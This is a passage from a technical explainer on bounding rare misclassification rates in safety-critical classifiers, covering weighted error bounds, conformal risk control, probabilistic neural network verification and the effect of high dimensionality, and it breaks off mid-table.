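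Even a perfect bound of this kind could not get below the rule of three without assumptions about the data. Consider a classifier that is right on all *n* examples but wrong on one kind of input, which makes up a share *p* of the inputs it will receive in service. With probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the examples include no input of that kind, and the data look the same as if the classifier never made an error. A claimed bound below about 3/*n* would then be wrong more than 5% of the time for some such classifier. Better theory could therefore let the engineers do without separate test data, but they would still need about 3,000 examples for a limit of 0.1% and three billion for one in a billion. These numbers are the same for a more capable classifier, although it is more likely to pass the test.

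### Replacing data with knowledge

Assumptions about the data can give a tighter bound than the rule of three, as the assumption of normal distributions did. Siemens asked in its rules whether somebody could prove that a misclassification cannot occur. For dangerous errors this is possible if the team knows enough about the shape of the classes. For example, the team may know that the green region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two green points stays inside it. Everything inside an imaginary rubber band stretched around the green training points must then be green. A classifier that outputs "green" only inside the band never makes a dangerous error, whatever the distribution of the points, and more data would only reduce its false alarms.

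Braband criticises the teams for making too little use of such knowledge. Few added assumptions of their own, even where the points were visibly spread evenly over the square, and some ignored the stated fact that the classes did not overlap. He recommends that safety engineers agree on models of the data for particular applications, as they already do for data transmission and hardware reliability.

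The data alone cannot prove that such a model is right. A small red island inside the green region would make the rubber-band classifier dangerous, and if no training point has landed on it, counting can show only that new points will land there less than about 3/*n* of the time. Evidence for the model has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of the sensor. Braband and Schäbe expect such evidence to be easier to find for sensor data whose structure engineers understand. A manufacturer can specify the range of colours a green signal lamp may emit, but nobody has a comparable description of all the camera images that show a signal at "go".

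## What happens to the bounds when errors carry weights?

When one miss weighs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the average weighted error in a test depends mostly on how many of the rare misses happen to occur. Suppose a signal reader misses a stop signal on one input in 100,000 and raises a false alarm on 2% of inputs. With weights of 1,000 and 1, its expected weighted error is 0.03 per input, of which misses contribute 0.01. A test on 100,000 inputs will find about 2,000 false alarms, with a standard deviation of 44, so it estimates their contribution reliably. But the test has a 37% chance of finding no misses, a 37% chance of finding one and a 26% chance of finding more, which would put the measured weighted error at about 0.02, 0.03, or at least 0.04. Misses make up about one error in 2,000 but cause 99.8% of the variance of the estimate.

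### No misses in 100,000 tests

Suppose the test found 2,000 false alarms and no misses, so the measured cost is 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to average costs, but its margin grows in proportion to the largest possible cost, *B*:

margin = *B* × √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*) = 1,000 × √(3.0 / 200,000) ≈ 3.9

This margin is almost 200 times the measured weighted error. If 10% of signals show "stop", a program that always answers "stop", and so never lets the train move, has a weighted error of only 0.9 per input. The bound therefore cannot rule out that the classifier is worse than this program. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take 3.7 billion tests.

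Bounding each kind of error separately and adding the results works much better. If each bound is allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, the probability of a miss is at most ln(40)/100,000, or 0.0000369, so misses contribute at most 0.037. False alarms occur on at most 2.09% of inputs and contribute at most 0.021. The total is at most 0.058, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from misses, although none have been observed. This total holds with at least 95% confidence because the chance that either bound fails is at most 5%.

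The split can be unequal, as long as the assessor fixes it before the test. Giving 4.5% to the misses and 0.5% to the false alarms lowers the total to 0.052. With many kinds of error, each one gets a smaller share. For the 30 errors of the obstacle detector, equal shares would raise the bound on an unobserved error from 3.0/*n* to 6.4/*n*, and the 30 contributions would add up. Grouping errors with similar weights and bounding each group's total is therefore sensible.

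### Bounds that use the variance

An assessor can also keep a single average and use the observed spread of the costs. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, compare several such bounds. One of them, the empirical Bernstein bound, is

average + *s* × √(2 ln(2/δ) / *n*) + 7*B* ln(2/δ) / (3(*n* − 1))

where *s* is the standard deviation of the observed costs. Here *s* is 0.14, so the middle term is only 0.001. The last term is 0.086. It allows for costly errors that are missing from the sample, and it shrinks with *n* instead of the square root of *n*.

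The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound in effect converts the total weight into an equivalent number of the heaviest errors. The 2,000 false alarms weigh as much as two misses, so the result is similar to the exact bound for two misses, but somewhat more conservative.

A third bound, by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, uses an imaginary gambler. To test a candidate value for the average weighted error, the gambler bets on each input in turn that its weighted error will be below the candidate. If the candidate is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The upper bound is the lowest candidate at which the gambler would have done so.

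| Method | 95% bound on the average cost |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.89 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.107 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 0.076 |
| Separate bounds, confidence split equally | 0.058 |
| Separate bounds, most of the 5% given to misses | 0.052 |
| Betting | 0.051 |

Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound when losses take only two values and the betting bound when they can take more. The normal approximation is as unreliable here as for plain counts of rare errors. It gives a bound of 0.021, but the classifier described at the start of this section, whose true expected loss is 0.03, would produce such a result in 37% of tests.

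Rare errors need more than the 1,000 to 10,000 examples that Bates and colleagues suggest are enough for a fairly tight bound. Ten errors in 10,000 tests give a 90% bound of 0.154%, which is 54% above the observed rate. The rule of three still applies to the error with the largest weight, so showing that misses contribute less than 0.001 would take three million random inputs.

### Testing more stop signals

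If 10% of signals show "stop", 100,000 random inputs include only about 10,000 that can reveal a miss. Engineers who know what each signal showed, for instance from the signalling system's records, can choose a better mix. They could test 50,000 images of each class, bound the two error rates separately, and multiply each by the true share of its class:

bound = 0.1 × 1,000 × bound on the miss rate + 0.9 × 1 × bound on the false alarm rate

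If the classifier again misses nothing and has the same false alarm rate, the contribution of misses falls from 0.037 to 0.007, and the total from 0.058 to 0.029. Sampling each class separately like this is called stratified sampling, and it helps even more with rarer classes. If one image in 10,000 shows a person on the track, 100,000 random images contain about ten people. Detecting all ten shows only that the miss rate is below 31%, at 97.5% confidence. Detecting the person in every one of 10,000 images that contain one would lower that bound to 0.037%.

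The correction requires the true share of each class. If the only evidence is that ten people appeared in 100,000 images, the true share could plausibly be as high as 1.8 in 10,000. The assessor has to use that higher figure and set aside part of the 5% for the uncertainty in the share. The images within each class must also resemble those in operation, because photographs of colleagues in bright vests at noon are little help in estimating how often the classifier misses children at dusk.

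Rafe and Das (2026), in *CHOIR*, state the same condition for a program that predicts injury severity from Texas crash records. Their guarantee still holds if groups of drivers become more or less common, but not if something changes within a group or a new group appears.

Importance sampling goes further by giving each input its own chance of selection. If an input has probability *p* in operation and *q* in the test, engineers multiply the weight of any error on it by *p*/*q*. The average is then correct, provided that every input that could cause an error has some chance of selection.

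Suppose a train has recorded a million unlabelled images, and the engineers can afford to label 50,000. The classifier was unsure about 50,000 of the million. The engineers label 25,000 of those and 25,000 of the rest. A miss would normally count as 1,000. If the classifier was unsure about the image, we multiply that by 0.05/0.5, so the miss counts as 100. For the other images we multiply it by 0.95/0.5, so a miss counts as 1,900.

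If nearly all misses are among the images the classifier is unsure about, the engineers will find more misses and get a steadier estimate. But if the classifier is sometimes confidently wrong, the estimate can be worse than one from a plain random sample. The largest weighted cost replaces *B* in the bounds, so an assessor who does not trust the classifier's confidence gets a looser bound when the test finds no misses. Testing equal numbers of "stop" and "go" images avoids this by lowering the largest weighted cost from 1,000 to 200.

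### Costs without an upper limit

All of these bounds require a limit on how large an error's weight can be. Bates and colleagues use a result from 1956 to prove that this limit is necessary unless one makes some other assumption. If weights can be arbitrarily large, any method that gives valid 95% upper bounds on the average weight for every distribution with a finite average must return infinity at least 95% of the time.

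Suppose that one input in ten million leads to a disaster. A test on 100,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case its results don't depend on the disaster's weight. But a disaster with a weight of a million adds 0.1 to the average weighted error per input, and one with a weight of a trillion adds 100,000.

A railway can usually set a limit from outside the data, such as the number of people on two full trains. Taking the limit from the test results is riskier. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) describes predictions of energies and forces between atoms, with *B* set to 95% of the largest loss in the calibration data. The results barely changed at 80%. This rule may be reasonable when large losses are common, but the largest observed cost in the signal test is 1, so it would remove misses from the calculation.

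Bates and colleagues also give a bound that replaces *B* with a limit on the ratio of the costs' standard deviation to their average. That limit is hard to justify for rare errors. For a single kind of error with probability *p*, the ratio is about 1/√*p*, so limiting it means assuming that the error is not too rare.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Engineers often want to use the same data to choose the classifier's threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple method for keeping an average loss below a limit α. The loss must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The total cost does not qualify, since a lower threshold for "stop" prevents misses but adds false alarms. The cost of misses alone does. For the signal reader, the method works as follows:

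1. The engineers set aside *n* labelled images that they did not use for training. They fix the cost of a miss at 1,000 and the limit α at 0.02 per image.
2. For each threshold, they add up the cost of the misses on the *n* images.
3. They add 1,000 once more, as if the classifier were going to miss the next image, and divide by *n* + 1.
4. They choose the highest threshold at which the result is at most α, because it gives the fewest false alarms.

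In symbols, the condition is

(total cost of misses + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 100,000 images, the engineers can accept one miss, since 2,000/100,001 is just under 0.02. With fewer than 49,999 images, the added 1,000 alone puts the ratio over the limit, and the classifier has to output "stop" for every image.

The proof assumes the images are exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. The next image is then equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1. If a threshold keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 images to at most α, the expected loss on the next one is also at most α. The engineers do not know the loss on that image, so they assume it is as large as possible, which can only make the threshold more cautious.

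A program can meet the limit α by doing nothing if the limit is set too high. Rafe and Das express the cost of leaving out the recorded injury as a fraction of the cost of a death. On this scale, the full cost of the recorded injuries averages only about 0.005 per driver in their test data, so any higher limit imposes no constraint. Similarly, if one image in 10,000 from a track camera shows a person, a detector that always reports an empty track has an average cost of 0.0001 of the maximum.

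The method also leaves some of the permitted loss unused. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) sorted images of everyday objects with a loss limit of 15% and 50 calibration images. The standard method had an average loss of 14.21%. Their improved version reached 14.95%, and the average number of possible labels it returned fell from 10.77 to 8.92. The unused part can be much larger when errors carry large weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it can be close to 2*B*/(*n* + 1), which in the signal example is the entire limit of 0.02.

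Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied the method to 3,414 images from French railway lines. Detectors drew boxes around signals, and the method enlarged the boxes until they missed at most 10% of the signals, or of the signals' area, on average. Two of the three ready-made detectors left too many signals without a box for any enlargement to be enough. Conformal risk control works only if the most cautious setting meets the limit. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by first setting how confident a detector must be to report an object, and then the size of the boxes and the set of possible classes.

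*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that can handle the total cost, including false alarms. The engineers list candidate settings and test each one. A setting passes if they can reject the hypothesis that its average cost exceeds the limit. They either correct for the number of settings, or test them in an order chosen without looking at the calibration data and stop at the first failure, which requires no correction. They may then use any setting that passed, including the one with the fewest false alarms in the calibration data.

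*CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, limits made-up content with conformal risk control, which needs only one adjustable setting, and limits omissions with Learn then Test, because they depend on two. Learn then Test may fail to find an acceptable setting, as happened to Khanmohammadi and colleagues when they allowed only 5% of accepted answers to be wrong.

Conformal risk control also extends to losses that rise and fall, but the guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) has an extra term of order √(log *m* / *n*) for *m* candidate settings. With 100 settings, 100,000 images and costs up to 1,000, that term is about 7 before any constant factor, so it is as useless here as Hoeffding's margin.

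### Safe on average, or safe this time?

Conformal risk control limits the average risk over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. As *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out, any single calibration set may still give a threshold whose true risk is too high, and the guarantee does not let the user set the rate of such failures.

In the signal example, if the engineers accept one miss in 100,000 images, the true cost of misses at the chosen threshold averages 0.02 over many calibration sets, but it exceeds 0.02 in about 41% of them and 0.04 in about 9%. One of the detectors that Andéol and colleagues retrained on railway images missed 12% in testing, despite the 10% limit. This does not contradict the guarantee.

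Risk-controlling prediction sets, the method of Bates and colleagues, give a guarantee for the threshold in use. The engineers compute an upper confidence bound on the cost of misses at every threshold, then choose the highest threshold for which this bound, and the bound at every lower threshold, is below α. They don't need to correct for the number of thresholds, because the true cost at the chosen threshold can exceed α only if the bound is too low at the one threshold where the true cost equals α. This happens at most 5% of the time.

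The stronger guarantee needs more data. With a limit of 0.02 and 95% confidence, 100,000 images are not enough even if none is misclassified. The engineers need about 150,000 error-free images, or a larger set if they want to allow for some misses. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample size of 7.47/ε × ln(1/δ) for keeping the probability of a miss below ε. Here ε is 0.00002 and δ is 0.05, so the engineers need 1.1 million images and can allow 11 misses.

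A railway that calibrates once and installs the result on every train should require the stronger guarantee. An unlucky calibration set would affect all of its trains for years, and its passengers would not benefit from other companies' better calibration sets. The average guarantee suits a system that engineers recalibrate often with fresh data. But a 95% guarantee does not limit the loss in the other 5% of cases, so when errors have very severe consequences, it is worth using a confidence level well above 95%.

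### Choosing the weights after seeing the errors

Both guarantees assume that the engineers set the weights before seeing the results. Suppose there are 20 kinds of miss, such as those caused by snow on the lamp or by low sun, and each happens on one input in 100,000. A test on 100,000 inputs will find about 20 misses, but about seven of the 20 kinds will not occur. Someone then looks at the misses, decides that the kinds that occurred are minor and gives them a weight of 1, but keeps a weight of 1,000 for the others.

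The test now contains no serious errors, so the rule of three puts the expected loss from them at no more than 0.03. The true expected loss averages 0.074 and is at least 0.04 in 97% of such tests, so a bound that should fail at most 5% of the time almost always fails. Conformal risk control also fails, putting the average loss at about 0.01. Its proof requires treating the next image like the calibration images, but the weights were fitted only to the calibration images.

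This can happen without any intention to cheat. Engineers naturally investigate the misses they find, and they may be right that each one was on a siding or at walking pace. But they do not check whether the cases that were classified correctly had similar mitigating circumstances.

The simplest remedy is to write down the cost matrix before the test, or several matrices if people disagree. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that engineers can calculate a threshold for each matrix and use the most cautious one, which keeps the average cost under each matrix within its own limit. Rafe and Das take a similar precaution by fixing their groups of drivers from the training data before using any calibration outcomes.

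Separate bounds for each kind of error let anybody choose the weights after the test. If the assessor fixes the kinds in advance and splits the 5% among them, all the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The railway company and the passengers' association could then each calculate a cost from the same test with its own weights. With 20 kinds, however, the bound for each unobserved kind is 6.0/*n*, and seven of them at a weight of 1,000 contribute up to 0.42, almost six times their true average cost.

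## Why are errors hard to count in high-dimensional data?

None of the bounds so far depends on the dimension of the input. Reading 3,000 random stop signals without an error is equally strong evidence whether each input has two values or two million.

Dimension matters when engineers try to learn more than they can from a random test, as they must when a limit is too strict to check by counting errors. They might check every possible input, assume that inputs close to a correctly classified one are classified correctly too, or calculate the error probability from a model of the data. These approaches can work well with two or three values per input and fail badly with thousands.

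### Checking every input

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 3,072 values. If each value has 256 possible levels, there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, so no computer can test them all.

A computer can sometimes settle a whole region of inputs at once, however. A program called a verifier takes a neural network, a region of inputs and a rule about the output. It either proves that no input in the region breaks the rule or finds one that does. But this answer does not distinguish a network that fails on a few inputs from one that fails on half the region. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore ask how many inputs break the rule. They call the share of such inputs in the region the violation rate, and give an algorithm that computes it exactly:

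1. Ask the verifier whether any input in the region breaks the rule. If none does, the region's violation rate is 0%.
2. Otherwise, ask whether any input obeys the rule. If none does, the violation rate is 100%.
3. If the region contains inputs of both kinds, cut it in half and start again with each half.

At the end, every piece has a violation rate of 0% or 100%, and the total is the sum of the sizes of the 100% pieces.

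Their toy network takes two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output must not be negative. For the input (1, 0), the first layer computes 5 and −1. The network replaces the −1 with 0 and outputs −5, which breaks the rule. In steps of 0.01, each input has 101 possible values, so there are 10,201 points. The algorithm counts 8,951 points that break the rule, a violation rate of 87.7%.

Ten inputs would give about 10²⁰ points. The algorithm can still be fast if a few large pieces cover most of the region, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Halving the range of each value in a 32 by 32 colour image once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, or about 10⁹²⁵.

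Marzari and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. The proof starts from a known #P-complete problem, counting the ways to make a logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and all of them must hold. The proof turns the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network computes "not *c*" as 1 − *c*, and it computes a clause with terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ as

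*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃))

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, so with 20 clauses it outputs 20 exactly when the whole formula is true. If the safety rule forbids an output of 20, the violations are exactly the inputs that make the formula true. A fast method of counting violations would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula, and almost no computer scientist expects such a method to exist.

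Even a rough count is hard to guarantee. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* that no fast algorithm without randomness can guarantee a count within a constant factor of the true one unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

These results concern the worst case, and counting can be hard even without many inputs. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, show that counting is #P-complete even for networks with a single input and three neurons per layer. They store the truth values of all the variables in the digits of one number. In base 4, a digit 1 means true and a digit 3 means false, so 0.131 stands for true, false, true. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ such numbers, and a network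 with enough layers can read the digits one after another. The proof covers only inputs of this form, and it is still open whether counting is as hard for such narrow networks when the input can be any number between 0 and 1. Counting is hard because there can be a huge number of cases that a network can treat differently. High dimension is the most common source of so many cases, but a single input with enough digits can also produce them.

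### Estimating the count

Marzari and colleagues also propose a randomised method, CountingProVe. It samples inputs that break the rule and cuts the region so that about half of the sampled violations lie on each side. It then keeps one side, chosen by a coin toss. It repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, then doubles that count once for every cut.

In the toy example, each of the 8,951 violations has a 1 in 32 chance of remaining after five cuts, so the last piece contains about 280 violations on average. Multiplying the count in that piece by 32 gives an estimate of the total that is right on average. Uneven cuts don't change that average, but they make the estimate vary more.

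CountingProVe's estimates are correct on average, but any single estimate can be too high. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^−β. CountingProVe therefore divides each estimate by 2^β, repeats the procedure *t* times and keeps the smallest result. This is a valid lower bound unless all *t* results are too high, which has probability at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and *t* = 350, that is 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Running the method on the inputs that obey the rule gives an upper bound in the same way. Since either bound can fail, the guarantee for the whole interval is about 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% in the paper.

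| Network | Exact count | CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs | 55.2% after 196 minutes | 54.1% to 57.5% after 34 minutes |
| 5 inputs | No result after 24 hours | 48.6% to 52.2% after 124 minutes |
| 10 inputs | No result after 24 hours | 74.3% to 77.2% after 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 (5 inputs) | No result after 24 hours | 2.4% to 5.2% after 240 minutes |

The first three networks are tiny, with two layers of 32 neurons. The last belongs to ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose 45 networks have become a standard test for verifiers. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, and scores five possible advisories, of which the lowest-scoring is chosen. Under the rule tested here, "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when another aircraft is distant and much slower, and 34 of the 45 networks break it. A violation is more like a false alarm than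 a miss, because the network advises a manoeuvre when there is no danger.

The intervals are too wide for safety work. On a second rule, which all 45 networks obey, CountingProVe could only bound the violation rates of the first five below limits of 2.3% to 2.9%. Much of this width comes from the method itself, which divides by 2^β, with β set to 0.02. Even if every input obeys the rule, this turns 100% into 98.6%, so the upper bound on violations is about 1.4% at best. Lowering it to 0.01% at the same confidence would require a β of about 0.00014 and some 48,500 repetitions instead of 350. An ordinary verifier does far better when there are no violations to count. It took 74 seconds to prove that network 3.3 never breaks the first rule, while CountingProVe took four hours to put the network's violation rate between 0% and 2.5%.

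Plain random sampling would also have done better. For the aircraft networks, CountingProVe used a sample size of three million to choose where to cut. If the violation rate is 3%, counting the violations among three million random inputs estimates it to within about 0.02 percentage points at 95% confidence. This takes seconds for networks of this size and gives the same kind of statistical guarantee as CountingProVe.

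Later methods are faster, and some give guaranteed bounds. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) divide the inputs into boxes and compute a guaranteed range for the network's output on each. If the whole range is safe or the whole range is unsafe, the program labels the box accordingly. Otherwise, it divides the box further. If the program stops early, the undecided boxes account for the gap between its lower and upper bounds. The exact rates below come from another program, ProVe_SLR, which took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network. ε-ProVe, the method from *Enumerating Safe Regions*, took about a minute or less.

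| ACAS Xu network | Exact violation rate | CountingProVe | ε-ProVe, upper bound | Boetius and colleagues, after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 1.30% to 3.61% | 3.61% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
| 4.9 | 0.15% | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.73% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5.8 | 2.20% | 1.96% to 4.65% | 4.52% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

ε-ProVe accepts a box as safe if a random sample from it contains no violations. If *n* samples are all safe, at least a fraction *R* of the box is safe with confidence 1 − *R*ⁿ. This is the formula for an error-free test again, with *R* in place of 1 − *p*. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use the same formula but let a collection of decision trees propose the boxes, which produces fewer and larger ones.

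The best use of these methods may be to locate violations as well as count them. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, look for regions where a network wrongly classifies states as safe, and retrain the network on examples from those regions. In their tests, this sped up certification and generally enlarged the certified regions, including for a small racing car. They use the approximate count only during training and get the final guarantee from an ordinary verifier.

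### A violation rate is not a risk

A violation rate gives every possible input equal weight, but a train encounters some inputs more often than others. Suppose a simple obstacle detector has two inputs, distance and brightness, and breaks its safety rule on 1% of all combinations. If those combinations occur only at light levels that no railway has, the detector never breaks the rule in use. If they are common at dusk on a busy line, it may break the rule on 10% of the inputs it receives. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the violation rate to estimate the probability of an unsafe action, but this works only if all inputs are equally likely.

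*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on single and multi-agent reinforcement learning, deals with networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. Violation rates were much higher when the test drew the memory's contents uniformly at random than when it kept to contents that could arise in use, because most random contents never occur.

The problem is more extreme for camera images, because almost all of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images look like static on an untuned television. A violation rate over all of them would describe how a signal reader handles static, and real photographs would make no measurable difference to it. The rule itself is also unclear. Engineers can define "distant and much slower" in terms of ACAS Xu's inputs, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a stop signal.

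If the operational distribution is known, a program can weight each region of the input space by its probability. Boetius and colleagues do this for networks that predict a person's income from census data. The number of possible inputs grows from 38,000 with four features to 2.4 billion with eight. Their program handled seven features in under half an hour but did not finish eight within an hour, even though the network had only ten neurons.

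Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assumed that the inputs follow a normal distribution and cut the regions more cleverly, by following the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. They left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided for ACAS Xu networks with five inputs, and 8% to 65% for rocket-landing networks with nine. They stopped subdividing much earlier in the second test, which explains some of the increase, but they acknowledge that high dimension still hampers their method in the worst case. A signal reader has thousands of inputs, and nobody knows the probability of each image.

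Random testing has none of these problems, because images taken from the railway already appear with the right frequencies. It still handles rare errors poorly, and *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) proves that every method based on independent random samples does too.

### Errors close to almost every input

Researchers have long known that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a network give the wrong answer. They call such altered images adversarial examples. Because of them, a signal reader that gets a test image right may not get all nearly identical images right.

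Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data whose shape they knew exactly. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions, either on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 around it. They trained a network on 50 million points to classify which sphere a point was on, and it then made no errors on ten million random points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate on the inner sphere was below three in ten million. Yet a search algorithm that started from random points on the inner sphere found errors an average of only 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

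On a unit sphere in 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. Whichever direction we call "up", a point's height is one of its coordinates, so nearly all points lie close to the equator for that direction.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, and all its errors lie in a cap around the north pole. In three dimensions, the cap starts at a height of 0.98, and half of all points are more than 1.27 away from it. In 500 dimensions, the cap starts at a height of 0.10, because only 1% of points are higher than that. Half of all points are within 0.10 of an error, and 99% are within 0.21.

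A cap is the arrangement that keeps errors as far away from other points as possible, so any other set of errors of the same size is even closer on average. With *n* dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √*n*

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The table gives the median distance to a cap:

| Error rate | 3 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 30,000 dimensions |
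|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.27 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| 0.01% | 1.40 | 0.17 | 0.021 |
| 0.00001% | 1.41 | 0.23 | 0.030 |

In 500 dimensions, cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of 100,000 only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that the distances were all close to the theoretical maximum for the networks' error rates, so the nearby errors were not caused by a particular design.

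Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives the usual definition. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of points that can lie farther than ε from a set containing at least half of all points. The data are concentrated if α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows, as it does for uniformly distributed points on a high-dimensional sphere and for many distributions made up of independent values.

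An error can be close to a point and still be unlikely. If we move a random point on the sphere by 0.18 in a random direction, the result is also a random point, so the chance of an error is still below three in ten million and the held-out bound remains valid. But the errors matter if something pushes inputs towards them, such as an attacker or a scratch on the lens that changes every image in the same way. An assessor also can't assume that a correct answer at a tested point means the answers are correct everywhere within, say, 0.2 of it.

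A simpler network in the same study shows how a classifier can be wrong in most directions and still almost never make a mistake. It rotates the input, multiplies the square of each coordinate by a learned number, and adds up the results. It is perfect only if all 500 learned numbers lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of them were outside this range, but the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. A typical point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the effects of numbers that are too high and too low cancel out. The network misclassifies only points that lie mostly along a few bad directions, and such points are extremely rare. Gilmer and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰ from a normal approximation. This approximation is unreliable so far from the average, so the exponent is rough, but no feasible random test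 would find these errors.

### Do real images behave like points on a sphere?

Concentration depends on how the data are distributed and on how one measures distance. *Better Gap-Hamming Lower Bounds via Better Round Elimination* (2009) compares the sphere with strings of zeros and ones, where the distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. About half of all such strings with 10,000 digits have fewer than 5,000 ones. Changing one digit brings only another 0.8% of strings into this set, and bringing in nearly all of them takes about 100 changes. That is 1% of the digits, and whether strings that far apart count as close depends on the application.

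Real images vary more in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and a photograph of a signal depends largely on a few things, such as the lamp, the distance, the weather and the light. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, leaves open whether real data have enough such structure to avoid the worst case.

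Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So the shape of the data does not force errors to be this close, and a better network could have the same error rate with errors much farther away. Other researchers had already made networks harder to fool without lowering their ordinary error rate. In 2019 Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues measured concentration on digits and small photographs, and also found that it could not explain all of the weakness of existing networks.

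The sphere result shows that even when a nearly perfect classifier is correct on millions of random inputs, the neighbourhoods around those inputs may not be safe, but it doesn't show that railway images must have errors near them. An assessor who wants to rely on neighbourhoods needs evidence about the particular classifier. That evidence has to cover the changes that occur on a railway, such as rain or a tilted camera, which can change pixel values a lot.

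### When dangerous examples are few

High dimension can also make a classifier worse on the class that matters most. Braband and Schäbe's worked example used one normally distributed measurement per object. Suppose instead that each object has 200 such measurements, all independent and with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The means of the dangerous and harmless classes are a distance of 3 apart. The engineers know all of this except where the means are. They estimate each class's mean by averaging its training examples, of which 100 are dangerous and 1,000 are harmless, and assign each new input to the class with the nearer estimated mean. This is a simple form of linear discriminant analysis.

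If the true means were known, the boundary would lie halfway between them, 1.5 standard deviations from each. Both error rates would be Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%.

The average of *n* examples has a typical error of 1/√*n* in each measurement. The squared errors add up over the 200 measurements to 200/*n*, which is 2 for the dangerous class and 0.2 for the harmless class. This affects the average squared distances from a new input to the two estimated means:

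| New input | To the estimated dangerous mean | To the estimated harmless mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 200 + 2 = 202 | 200 + 9 + 0.2 = 209.2 | 7.2 |
| Harmless | 200 + 9 + 2 = 211 | 200 + 0.2 = 200.2 | 10.8 |

The 200 is the input's own variation, and the 9 is the squared distance between the true means. The difference varies from one input to the next, with a standard deviation of 2√(9 + 2 + 0.2), or 6.69. The classifier makes an error when the difference has the wrong sign, so

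miss rate = Φ(−7.2 / 6.69) = 14.1%

false alarm rate = Φ(−10.8 / 6.69) = 5.3%

The misses have more than doubled, while the false alarms have become rarer. The estimated dangerous mean is less accurate, which makes it farther away from everything, including the dangerous inputs themselves. In general, with *d* dimensions, a separation of Δ, and *n*₁ dangerous and *n*₂ harmless examples, the miss rate is about

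Φ(−(Δ² + *d*/*n*₂ − *d*/*n*₁) / (2√(Δ² + *d*/*n*₁ + *d*/*n*₂)))

and swapping *n*₁ and *n*₂ gives the false alarm rate. The next table keeps the separation and the number of examples the same, so the additional measurements carry no information about the class.

| Dimensions | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Both rates with a corrected threshold |
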